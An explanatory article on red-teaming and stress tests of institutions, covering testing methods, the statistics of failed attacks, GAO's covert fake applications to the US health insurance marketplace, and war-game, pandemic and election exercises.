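# Red-teaming and outside stress tests of institutions and algorithms

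## What it means to test an institution or an algorithm by attacking it

In red-teaming, a group of people acts as an adversary against an organisation, a procedure or a piece of software so that its owners can repair the weaknesses before someone exploits them. The practice began in the armed forces and in computer security, and has since spread to bodies that make decisions about other people, such as benefit agencies, election authorities and the companies that set limits on what an AI model may do. A governance system is the set of rules, people and software that together make binding decisions about others. A false statement on a form or a telephone call to a helpful clerk may work as well as hacking when attacking such a system.

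A city office that grants building permits might ask householders to fill in an online form and upload an engineer's certificate. A program would score each application for risk, approve those with low scores at once and send the rest to one of twelve clerks. The city could check this office in several ways, and each would reveal different faults.

An audit compares what the permit office does with what its rules require. The auditor reads the procedures, pulls two hundred old files and counts how many lack a certificate. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US standards agency, calls this kind of review of documents, logs and settings "examination", and calls hands-on work with the system "testing". Testing usually gives a more accurate picture, but it can bring the system down, whereas examination barely disturbs it. An audit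 would catch clerks who skip a step, but it would miss a well-forged certificate because the file would be complete.

In a penetration test, specialists try to get past the technical defences. They might log in as a clerk or alter a risk score in the database. Three of the seven definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry mention specific constraints on the testers.

A red team is a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", according to the official US definition in NIST's *red team* entry. The team starts from something an adversary wants, such as a permit for a house on a flood plain, and takes any agreed route to it. It might forge a certificate, or split one large project into four small ones that each score low. Each of these is an attack path, a sequence of steps from ordinary access to a harmful result. Practitioners use "red team" and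 "penetration test" loosely, and a penetration test is often one part of a red team's work.

A stress test simulates extreme conditions to see whether an organisation still works, and it needs no adversary. For example, the scenario might be that a storm has hit the city, five thousand repair applications arrive in a week, and four of the twelve clerks cannot get to their desks. In *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), the law professor Rory Van Loo compares ordinary risk forecasting to a blood test, which yields information about the patient's heart, and stress testing to a treadmill test, which shows how the heart behaves under load.

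The "red" in red-teaming comes from Cold War simulations that analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US military in the early 1960s. A red team stood for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States, and in computer security the defenders are still called the blue team. Stress tests are much older. Van Loo traces them to sixteenth-century engineering, where they assessed whether a structure would survive a storm, earthquake or flood. Cardiologists later stress-tested patients on treadmills, and in 2009 the US Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced a stress test for banks, "to use the medical term".

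### The stages of a test

The organisation being tested usually chooses the target, though it is also the one that a failure would embarrass. NIST's guide lets an organisation list systems that testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. This is sensible, but it can exclude the very systems an attacker would target. NIST also recommends considering an attack on a copy when a test could expose personal data or stop a service. It warns that copies usually differ from the live system, so testers miss weaknesses. The problem is worse for an institution, because its staff cannot be copied.

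The next step is to write a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. A common error is mirror-imaging, which a glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines as the biased assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's worldview, values, goals and way of deciding. The permit office's likelier opponent may be a builder who has filed three hundred applications and knows which clerk is in a hurry on Fridays, but its computer staff will tend to picture a hacker. NIST advises covering both the most likely and the most damaging attacks, including those by the system's own administrators.

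The testers also need some level of access. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* distinguishes black-box tests, in which the testers know only the identity of the target, from white-box tests, in which they have the full documentation and source code. Grey-box tests fall in between, and the testers might have an ordinary user's account. A team with too little access can spend its whole budget learning what a patient criminal or a former clerk already knows. Extensive access lets the team find deeper faults, but it then cannot show what a stranger could have done. NIST suggests that a team attacking from both outside and inside start from outside, before it learns things an outside attacker would not know.

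Rules of engagement are detailed guidelines and constraints set before the test starts (NIST, 2008). They state what the testers may touch, when they must stop and whom they must tell. They also settle whether the test is covert, meaning that the staff who operate the system do not know about it. Covert tests cost more and carry more risk, but they better show how the system is run on an ordinary day, because the staff are not on special alert. Only a small group knows in advance, and NIST lists this group as one meaning of "white team".

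A test can go wrong when people who need to know about it are outside that group. In September 2019 Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security firm Coalfire Labs, broke into the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. The state's judicial branch had hired them and, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), had authorised physical tests at five locations. But the officers who arrested them answered to a different public body. Six law enforcement officials told the two men that they were free to go, according to their lawyer Diaz (2026) in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. They were still jailed, at first on charges of burglary and possession of burglary tools, and the criminal case against them ended only in early 2020. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses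 Cleared* (2020) attributed the incident to a miscommunication between the state courts and local police. The county settled in January 2026 for $600,000. Eleven years before the arrests, NIST's guide had recommended that a test plan identify any need to inform law enforcement and that guards know how to verify a tester's story.

Testers' main handicap during an attack is time. They have a few weeks and avoid methods that might do damage, while criminals can wait and use whatever works. Covert teams in particular tend to exploit the most basic weakness that gets them in, so their success doesn't show what else is wrong. They can also do harm. NIST's remedy is to stop at the point where the next step would cause damage, which is often enough to show that the damage was possible. In the permit office, that could mean withdrawing the false application once the approval appears on the screen,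 before construction starts.

The report can fail by describing an incident without explaining its cause. If it says only that a clerk accepted a forged certificate, the city may discipline the clerk when the underlying problem is that no clerk can check certificates against the engineers' register. NIST asks for root causes, a record of the tactics that failed as well as those that worked, and restraint in singling out individuals whom the testers fooled.

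Many findings do not lead to effective remediation, the changes that the organisation makes in response. The office may lack money, or may block only the forgery that the team used. NIST also warns of a conflict of interest when the same person conducts the assessment and has to deal with its findings. A retest, in which the team repeats the attack after the repair, guards against some of these problems. A superficial patch will pass if the team replays the identical attack, so a retest is more useful when the testers can vary the method.

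### Why outsiders, and what they lack

The permit office could have its own staff attack the system, since they know it best and cost less. But they also know which questions their manager would rather not hear, and they share the assumptions that produced the weakness. Van Loo observes that government agencies, left to themselves, often design exercises that obscure their failures. NIST gives two reasons to bring in third parties: an independent view and expertise the organisation lacks. In principle, an outsider whose career does not depend on the permit office has no stake in whether it passes.

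In practice, testers' independence is a matter of degree. The organisation under test often pays for the test and picks the target. A firm that hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be gentle, and a tester paid per finding has some reason to inflate the count.

Outsiders also start with less access, context and authority than insiders. They need permission to get in, and because their access creates a risk, NIST wants organisations to vet them and to consider making them liable for damage. NIST's example of missing context is industrial control equipment, which an ordinary security tester may not know how to probe safely. In the permit office, an outsider may not know that a strange-looking rule exists because of a court case. Outsiders also can't order repairs, so a team can report proof that the office accepts forgeries and the office may still do nothing.

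### What a result can prove

Suppose the red team gets its permit with a forged certificate. This shows that an attack path exists, but almost nothing about how often people use it. The number of bad permits in a year is roughly the number of forgeries submitted multiplied by the share that gets through. A team that submits ten forgeries and gets seven past the clerks has a rough idea of that share, but no information about how many forgeries other people submit. Its results therefore can't establish what fraction of issued permits are fraudulent, whether seven in ten or one in a thousand. To estimate that fraction, an auditor has to draw a random sample of past permits and telephone the engineers.

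Failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither proves the password safe nor supports the claim that it is unsafe.

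When every attack in a test fails, statistics can still put an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% level, the upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3, and for small p the left side is about −np. So the upper limit is about 3/n, which is about 3% after 100 failures (the exact figure is 2.95%) and about 0.3% after 1,000.

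In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons who reported operations with no complications to use this "rule of three" when n is above 30. The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, shows that planners who use the limit in later calculations to be cautious can make worse decisions. Winkler and his colleagues prefer to combine the zero with whatever else is known. For example, if the clerks telephone every engineer on the official register, 3% is probably far too high.

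The more serious worry for security is that an attacker can keep trying. If a system's true rate of successful attacks is at the 3% limit, an attacker who makes another hundred independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Where one success is enough to do the harm, a hundred failed test attacks offer little reassurance.

The bound also covers only attempts of the same kind as those the team made. A surgeon's next patient is reasonably similar to the last hundred, but the next attacker may try something different. If all hundred attempts used forged certificates, the 3% applies only to forged certificates of about that quality, not to a builder who splits the project in four or bribes an inspector. Herley describes this as an attacker who "steps outside" the model. The attempts may also not be independent, since a hundred copies of one forgery amount to little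 more than a single attempt. There is no population of possible attacks from which a tester could draw at random, so the bound cannot be extended to attacks that nobody has thought of.

Herley also argues that, since no observation can show that a safeguard is unnecessary, new findings can only justify adding safeguards, and old ones pile up. A permit office that adds a form after every red-team exercise will eventually be very hard to cheat, but also very hard for honest householders to use. His argument concerns claims with no time limit, so a city can avoid the problem by committing to a target it can check, such as letting through fewer than one in fifty test forgeries this year.

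### Van Loo's argument about official stress tests

Van Loo's case for stress tests begins with people's tendency to underestimate a danger that has repeatedly failed to cause a disaster. NASA saw insulation foam break off the external fuel tank on several space shuttle launches, once damaging a wing. Each safe return made the foam look less dangerous. In 2003, foam punctured the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and seven people died. Van Loo argues that a simulated disaster should correct this tendency by making officials experience the event before it happens.

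His complaint is that the exercises US agencies actually run seldom have this effect. He looks at three fields, public health, natural disasters and banking, and finds the same defects recurring:

- **Oversight.** Congress has imposed stress tests on banks and other private firms, but agencies test themselves if and when they choose. Their heads tend to stay away and leave the exercise to midlevel staff.
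- **Transparency.** Results usually stay inside the agency, so neither the public nor, in some cases, Congress can press for repairs.
- **Imagination.** Scenarios tend to repeat the last crisis.
- **Consequences.** The exercises rarely grade anyone. Often the script fixes the scale of the harm in advance, and participants never learn how many lives a better decision would have saved.

He would have Congress mandate regular tests where the stakes justify them, give an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office a role in supervising them, and make publication the default. He would also have the final reports estimate the damage poor preparation would cause.

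Van Loo's diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, as he acknowledges. Disasters are rare and each unfolds differently, so nobody can say what a better exercise would have prevented. He warns of hindsight bias, accepts that even the flawed exercises may have averted something worse, and calls his proposals working hypotheses. His suggestion that agencies avoid harsh evaluations partly because a harsh report might leak also creates a tension in his argument. If he is right, a duty to publish could by itself lead to softer tests, and would help only if someone outside the agency also controlled their design. Secrecy is also easier to justify in red-teaming than in disaster drills, because attackers could follow a published attack path that hasn't been fixed.

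Van Loo wrote mainly about agencies rehearsing for emergencies, so applying his claim to deliberate attacks on benefit programmes, voting software or AI models is an extrapolation. But it yields predictions that such cases can test. Repairs should be more likely where an outside body can demand the test, the findings become public, the attackers may choose their own methods, and failure has consequences for the organisation. A voluntary, secret exercise that led promptly to a thorough redesign would be evidence against his claim.

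## False applicants sent to the US health insurance marketplace

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has repeatedly invented people, applied for subsidised health insurance in their names through the federal marketplace, and recorded how far each application got. The marketplace was set up under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, often called Obamacare, and sells private insurance in about thirty states, mainly through HealthCare.gov. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the marketplace.

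Most customers qualify for a tax credit that lowers their premium, and the government can pay this credit to the insurer in advance. CMS estimated that it made nearly $124 billion in advance payments in 2024, for about 19.5 million people across the federal and state marketplaces.

### How the marketplace checks an applicant

The credit depends on the income a household expects in the coming year, which nobody can fully verify when the application arrives, so the marketplace does some checks at the start and the rest later. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025), GAO's testimony to Congress on its tests, describes the sequence. Applicants on HealthCare.gov first answer questions drawn from their credit reports, and those who fail can send identity documents instead. Software called the Data Services Hub then compares the applicant's Social Security number, citizenship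 and expected income with government records, including those of the tax authority. If something does not match, the marketplace asks for supporting documents, but coverage can begin before they are due. After the year ends, enrollees file a tax return that compares the credit paid with the credit their actual income justified.

Insurance brokers can fill in the whole application for a customer on private websites that CMS has approved. They must have the customer's consent, and CMS expects them to verify the customer's identity. Brokers handled 55% of active plan choices on HealthCare.gov for 2021 and 78% for 2024, according to *Fraud in Marketplace Enrollment and Eligibility* (Pestaina, Wallace and colleagues, 2025). Insurers pay brokers a commission, which ASPE, the health department's policy research office, puts at $5 to $30 per member per month. From 2021 to 2025, a temporary increase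 in premium subsidies let many of the poorest customers pay no premium. A broker could then enrol people without their knowledge, and no bill would arrive to alert them.

### One false application, step by step

In October 2024 a GAO investigator clicked on an online advertisement that promised a monthly cash payment, and reached an insurance broker. The broker did not recognise the advertisement and explained that the money would go towards premiums. GAO had given its invented applicant a Social Security number that the government had never issued, and an income low enough to qualify for a subsidy. The annual enrolment season had not begun, so the investigator used a special enrolment period for people on low incomes, who at that time could enrol by stating their income without proof.

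Nobody asked for identity documents. The broker's software flagged the number as unverified, because CMS had begun that month to require verifiable numbers on applications from brokers. The broker telephoned the marketplace's call centre, the applicant agreed to let the call continue without them, and the application went through with the invalid number. The marketplace then requested documents to support the applicant's number, citizenship and income. GAO sent none, but the marketplace wrote back that it had verified the income from the documents the applicant had submitted.

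GAO made three other applications that month. The call centre also accepted an invalid number from a second broker. The two applications made directly on HealthCare.gov failed the credit-report questions, as GAO had expected, because invented people have no credit history. Both passed after the investigators sent forged identity documents, and in one case the marketplace never questioned citizenship or income. All four applicants received fully subsidised coverage for November and December 2024, at a combined cost of about $2,350 a month. Every deadline for missing documents fell after the end of the year, so this round did not test whether the marketplace would eventually remove false applicants.

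In the next round, which ran longer, GAO applied for 2025 coverage for twenty invented people, the original four and sixteen new ones. The marketplace approved nineteen, and GAO abandoned the twentieth application when the broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one enrolment because the applicant had not proved citizenship. The other eighteen still had coverage in September 2025, and the government was paying insurers a total of over $10,000 a month for them.

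GAO had run similar tests for the years 2014 to 2016. It reported in 2016 that federal and state marketplaces had approved its fictitious applicants, and that nearly all of the applicants kept their coverage even though they sent forged documents or no documents. Bagdoyan calls the new results "generally consistent" with the earlier ones.

### What nineteen out of twenty means

Suppose every application like GAO's has the same chance p of approval, independently of the others. The exact 95% interval for p leaves out values that would make GAO's result too unlikely. At the lower limit, nineteen or more approvals in twenty would occur only 2.5% of the time:

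20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.751.

At the upper limit, nineteen or fewer approvals would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.999.

The interval therefore runs from about 75% to 99.9%. Leaving out the abandoned application gives nineteen out of nineteen and raises the lower limit to about 82%. Eighteen of the twenty kept coverage until September, which gives an interval of about 68% to 99%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because one team prepared all the applications, so they are unlikely to be fully independent. Still, on any of these counts, an applicant of this kind was much more likely to succeed than to fail.

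The interval applies to applications like GAO's. It does not estimate the share of real enrollees who are fraudulent, and GAO warns that its results cannot be generalised to all enrollees.

The tests also only partly represented the most likely attacker, a dishonest broker. Because the subsidy goes to the insurer, someone who invents an applicant gains little beyond medical care under a false name, while a broker earns a commission every month. GAO's investigators played dishonest customers, and as far as the published results show, the brokers they dealt with believed them. But the roughly 275,000 complaints CMS received between January and August 2024 came from real customers who said someone had enrolled them or switched their plan without consent. The tests are still relevant to dishonest brokers, who could exploit the same weak checks to invent customers, but the investigators did not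 try the more common fraud of misusing a real person's details.

### What the records add

GAO searched the marketplace's data for signs of misuse among real enrolments. It found over 29,000 Social Security numbers that were each used for more than a year's worth of subsidised coverage within 2023, or 0.21% of the numbers used to receive the credit. The most heavily used number had over 71 years of coverage across more than 125 policies. For 2024 the count was about 66,000, or 0.37%. Both identity theft and typing errors can cause this.

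GAO also looked for applications on which at least three different brokers had submitted changes for the same start date. It considers these changes likely unauthorised, because few customers would choose plans with three brokers at once. GAO found at least 30,000 such applications in 2023 and at least 160,000 in 2024, when they made up 1.5% of the relevant applications. The search excludes applications on which only two brokers submitted changes, so the true number with unauthorised changes may be higher.

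The data indicate the scale of the problem better than twenty test cases can, but they rarely show why something happened. The covert tests showed that a call centre would help a broker get past a warning, and that the marketplace could "verify" an income from documents that did not exist. Both data searches would also miss an applicant like the one who answered the advertisement, who had only one broker and whose Social Security number appeared on only one policy. That applicant would appear only among the enrollees for whom GAO found no matching tax return. GAO could not match over $21 billion of the credits paid for 2023 to a return, about 32% of the total for enrollees who gave a Social Security number. That sum also includes credits for real people who did not file a return and may have been entitled to the full amount.

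### What CMS repaired

GAO made eight recommendations in February 2016, after its early tests, and now lists six as implemented. One of the six asked CMS to deal with Social Security numbers it could not verify, and CMS finished the software changes in January 2019. Applicants with never-issued numbers still got coverage in 2024. GAO had closed the recommendation because CMS had built the new functions, which is a weaker standard than a successful retest.

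Another recommendation led CMS to assess the marketplace's fraud risks in 2018. CMS rated the likelihood that applicants would use forged documents to resolve mismatches as low, a rating whose definition included "no reports of risk occurring". The same assessment noted that GAO had already used forged documents in this way. CMS never turned the assessment into an antifraud strategy, and by December 2025 it had not updated the assessment, although annual spending on the credit had more than doubled. CMS told GAO that it would update the assessment by the end of that year.

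The biggest fixes came after customers complained. In July 2024 CMS began blocking brokers from changing the enrolment of anyone who was not already their customer, unless that person joined a three-way call with the broker and the call centre. CMS reported that plan changes involving brokers then fell by nearly 70%. It also suspended 850 brokers on suspicion of misconduct, but had reinstated all of them by May 2025, saying it needed to follow its legal procedures better.

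GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (July 2026) found that the new barrier did not cover every new enrolment, and that call-centre staff confirmed a customer's identity with details such as name, address and date of birth, which a stranger may be able to look up. CMS officials acknowledged that people had posed as customers on these calls. The state marketplaces in California, Georgia and New Mexico instead use one-time passcodes to confirm consent, though California also accepts a three-way call. Officials in two of the three states said unauthorised enrolment was not a significant problem there. CMS officials said the stronger controls might be the reason, though GAO cautions that those states may differ in other ways.

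The July report made two recommendations: stronger controls on consent, access to records and notification of customers, and periodic reviews of whether those controls work. The health department agreed to both and said it was preparing to require a one-time confirmation from customers. GAO said its wider investigation, which includes the covert tests, was still under way, so the July report is not the final account of the twenty applicants.

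This history fits poorly with the prediction drawn from Van Loo's argument and suggests that publicity alone is not enough. An outside body ran the tests, chose its own methods and published the results, yet much the same attack worked a decade later. Failing the tests had no consequence, because GAO can recommend repairs but cannot order them.

### The dispute over how common fraud is

GAO released its first results on 3 December 2025, while Congress was arguing over whether to extend a temporary increase in subsidies. Three Republican committee chairmen had requested the work, and one of them, Jim Jordan, said that it "confirms what we already knew", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *ACA marketplace allowed possible fraud through fake enrollees, GAO says*. Roll Call's *ACA marketplace allowed fake enrollees, possible fraud, GAO says* (2025) reported that critics of the subsidies wanted every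 enrollee to pay a minimum premium so that "phantom enrollees" could not build up unnoticed. The increase expired at the end of December.

The health department went much further in June 2026, when it asserted that 5.6 million people had been fraudulently enrolled in 2025. It said the administration had removed 2.9 million of them, which matched the fall in enrolment for 2026. Appleby (2026) reported in *Kennedy, Oz Contend Fraud Crackdown, Not Skyrocketing Prices, Led Millions To Leave* that policy experts dispute this explanation. Customers' average premium payments had risen by 58%, which would drive many people away even without fraud. According to Michigan Public (2026), many experts also see nothing suspicious in the earlier growth in enrolment, because Congress had spent billions of dollars making the insurance cheaper.

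GAO's evidence favors the experts in this argument. The department's figure is about a quarter of everyone enrolled in 2025, while each suspicious pattern in GAO's data affected less than 2% of the records searched. Those searches were too narrow to set an upper limit, but they don't support the department's figure. The covert tests show that fraud would be easy but don't measure how much occurs.

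A payment can also be incorrect without fraud. Pestaina and colleagues give the example of a driver who expects to earn $27,000 but finds extra work and earns $37,650. Her insurer receives $1,047 too much, even though she did not lie.

### Blocking false applicants and excluding eligible ones

CMS has reasons for some of its leniency. It lets a second person enrol with a Social Security number already in use because that person may be the rightful owner, and the first may have stolen or mistyped the number. It stopped using prison records to question applicants after finding that they wrongly flagged many people. For several years it also suspended its check for missing tax returns, partly because the pandemic had disrupted the processing of returns.

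Whether requiring more documents from applicants is worthwhile depends heavily on how common fraud is, which GAO's tests cannot measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new requirement stops 90% of false applicants but also drives away 5% of eligible ones, who miss the letter or cannot find the paperwork. If 1% of a million applications are false, the requirement stops 9,000 of them and excludes 49,500 eligible people. If 10% are false, it stops 90,000 and excludes 45,000 eligible people.

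In June 2025, CMS moved to tighten its checks by abolishing the special enrolment period that GAO's first four applicants had used and adding rules on proof of income. It also planned to charge a $5 monthly premium to people whose free plans renewed automatically without updated information, to make sure they knew they were enrolled. A federal court put some of these rules on hold.

On 31 August 2026 CMS cancelled enrolments covering more than 760,000 people, which it described as unauthorised. *Trump administration halts Obamacare enrollment for 760,000, citing suspected fraud* (Williams, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance said the move could save $2.2 billion. Some of those people were legitimate customers. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026) reported in October that CMS had reinstated a small number, and that more errors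 might surface when people tried to use their insurance. By then CMS was examining another 419,000 sign-ups and had told insurers to report which enrollees did not respond to letters or calls. Failing to respond is weak evidence of fraud, because real customers also ignore letters, and a careful fraudster can reply with forged documents, as GAO's investigators did.

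## Role-played crises in war, public health and elections

GAO's investigators tested the checks on individual subsidy applications. But some weaknesses appear only when several officials have to act at once, under pressure and with incomplete information. Organisations look for these by staging role-played crises, in which people play officials, opponents and journalists responding to an invented emergency.

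The simplest kind of role-played crisis is the tabletop exercise. *Exercise Descriptions*, training material from the US disaster agency FEMA, describes players who sit together and discuss what they would do, consulting their real plans and procedures. In more advanced versions, a facilitator releases the scenario in steps, as written messages or simulated telephone calls, and the players' decisions affect what happens next. A game adds competing teams, and umpires may decide the consequences of each move. In a functional exercise, staff respond in real time, although the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated.

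Planners script a timeline of events, called injects. Guidance from NACCHO, which represents US county and city health departments, restricts the handbook containing scenario details to the people who run and evaluate the exercise. In a template from ShakeOut, an earthquake-drill programme, controllers set the pace and simulators play whoever is absent, such as reporters or next of kin. The organisers then write an after-action report, which under FEMA guidance lists strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions.

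A tabletop exercise for the city permit office might bring together the director, the city's lawyer and an aide to the mayor. They receive a message that a storm has damaged five thousand houses, then another that the mayor has promised on television to approve every repair within two days. If the lawyer thinks the mayor can waive the engineer's certificate and the director disagrees, the exercise has revealed an ambiguity about the mayor's authority that testing the office with a forged certificate would not have exposed. The exercise may also show that nobody thought to call the engineers.

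### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held a $250 million war game that Congress had ordered. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists over 13,500 participants at 25 locations, some in live manoeuvres and others in computer simulations. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) describes the central contest, set in 2007, in which a Blue team of 350 played the United States and a Red team of 90 played a hostile state in the Gulf. The purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that superior information and technology would let US forces win quickly.

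Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who distrusted the idea, commanded Red. Blue opened with an ultimatum demanding surrender, so he assumed an attack was coming and struck first. He had sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights, which left Blue little to intercept. Missiles launched from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defences while speedboats full of explosives rammed it. Nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank in about ten minutes.

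Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to rehearse a landing and were available for only 36 hours. The landing made no sense without a fleet, so General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told the umpires to refloat the ships.

According to Van Riper's report to his superiors, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the umpires then asked how many ships Blue needed to carry on, and on that basis ruled that Red had destroyed only four, none of them a major warship. A retired naval officer who had assessed the damage later learned that a fault in the simulation had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every such hit, his toll fell by one ship. This fault therefore doesn't explain the defeat, though the simulation may have favoured Red in other ways, for example by placing the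 fleet too close to the enemy coast.

From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper in giving orders to Red's forces. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. Under that day's night rules, only Blue could start a fight. When Blue's planners could not assemble enough force to take four islands, the umpires had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's commander, so the umpires scripted his location each day until a scheduled raid killed him. Van Riper stepped down six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

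Kernan defended these decisions that September in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Millennium Challenge was an experiment to test concepts, and that an opposing force in an experiment is "freethinking" but "not unconstrained", because time and troops are limited. This is a good defence of the restart, since leaving thousands of people idle for two weeks would have taught nobody anything, and the umpires could have refloated the fleet while keeping the first result as a finding. But it does little to justify the later scripting. Once the umpires decided where Red's weapons stood and when they could fire, a Blue victory could not show how the concept would fare against a real opponent. In its own report, which the public did not see for about a decade, Joint Forces Command conceded that "the end state was scripted",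 as Zenko found.

When Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942, several of their carriers sank in the game. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), and Japan then lost the real battle.

The effects of the 2002 defeat are unclear. Officials said at first that the game had validated every major concept, but at the September briefing Kernan put forward only two of the four main ones. He held back "effects-based operations", the coordinated use of military and other national power, and "operational net assessment", a method of analysing an adversary as a set of connected systems. Both had been central to Blue's plan, but Kernan blamed immature tools and did not mention the lost fleet. The clearest effect was on Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, who told Zenko that he set up at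 least twenty red teams in later posts.

Van Riper handed in six copies of his report and received no reply. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) recounts how Nate Jones, then on its staff, requested the report in 2013 and waited eleven years for a partly censored copy. In *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Van Riper told Jones, "Some of the things that we learned were never shared." Anderson, who had served on the red team, and Dilegge wrote in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that the command's credibility never recovered. In March 2026, during US military operations against Iran, Hot Air's *America Lost an Infamous Wargame to Iran. That's Why We're Winning Now* (2026) revived the argument and attributed US success to the old defeat.

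### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic. The series of exercises began in January with a tabletop for the department's own staff and ended with a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) gives no head count, but it lists as participants 12 states, 19 federal bodies, 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments or regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and more than a hundred private partners. More than 35 operations centres were staffed for the exercise.

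In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home, and the first US case appears in Chicago. Play started 47 days after that case, when the scenario's forecasts projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The planners chose these numbers to set the severity of the crisis, so they don't measure the players' performance.

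The most important finding was that HHS, which federal plans named as the leader of the response, had no power to give tasks to other departments and no money to reimburse them. FEMA can do both in a disaster by drawing on a relief fund under the Stafford Act, but participants could not agree whether that law covered a pandemic. They were also unsure how the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies produce scarce supplies.

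Other findings concerned communication. HHS and FEMA kept their information in separate systems and each sent its own briefings to the White House, so people were unsure which were official. States did not know where to send requests for supplies. During play, only three of the twelve states said they were unclear about how vaccines and the national stockpile would be distributed, but nearly all of them said so at the meeting afterwards. Without that meeting, the organisers would have underestimated how many states were unclear.

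The report also warned that the country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and that HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a pandemic strain appeared. Specialists already knew some of this, and manufacturing capacity can be measured without a role-play. The confusion over who could order what is harder to find by reading written plans, because each department's plan may look complete by itself.

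HHS dated the final report January 2020, the month in which the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. The department told readers to keep the report in a locked container and share it only with those who needed it. An October draft was marked "not to be disclosed", according to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. HuffPost, relaying the same investigation, reported that the administration did little about many of the lessons. In March 2020 President Donald Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, and within days FEMA took over coordinating the response. This settled the question of authority, which the exercise had raised seven months earlier.

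Five months was too short to build factories, and only Congress could have supplied the money, but a legal opinion on the Stafford Act and an agreed chain of command would have cost very little. The episode fits Van Loo's complaint that agencies do not share their results and face no penalty for ignoring them.

Governments have continued to run pandemic exercises. In April 2025 the World Health Organization held Exercise Polaris, in which more than fifteen countries responded to an outbreak of a fictional virus. Britain held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, that autumn. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry had recommended holding such an exercise at least every three years and publishing a report within three months, unless national security prevented publication. A publication deadline would address the secrecy that surrounded Crimson Contagion, but it would not require anyone to fix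 the problems an exercise finds.

### The Transition Integrity Project

In US presidential elections, each state appoints electors, usually according to its popular vote, and Congress counts the electors' votes on 6 January. Rosa Brooks and Nils Gilman founded a private group in December 2019 because they feared that the Trump administration might disrupt the election. In June 2020 the group role-played what might happen if a candidate refused to accept the result.

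The Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes four games with 67 players in all, including former senior officials from both parties, campaign staff and journalists. Seven teams of two or three people played the Trump and Biden campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. They played matrix games, which have few fixed rules. A team proposes any action it likes, the other teams argue about whether it would work, and umpires use dice to help decide whether it succeeds.

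Each game began from a different election result:

| Starting point | How the game ended |
|---|---|
| Unclear result | Rival electors from Michigan; two men claimed the presidency on inauguration day |
| Clear Biden win | The Trump team contested the result, then turned to pardons and business deals |
| Trump won the electors but lost the popular vote | The Biden team withdrew its concession and encouraged western states to threaten secession; no resolution by inauguration day |
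| Narrow Biden win | Two state legislatures sent rival electors for Trump; four Republican senators broke ranks and Biden took office |

In all four games the Trump team cast doubt on the official results from the start. The organisers concluded that a determined candidate could contest the result into January, and that political pressure might matter more than legal rules. They noted that federal law gave Congress little guidance on resolving irregularities on 6 January. In the first game, Republican officials used this gap to claim that Vice President Mike Pence could accept or reject electors as he wished.

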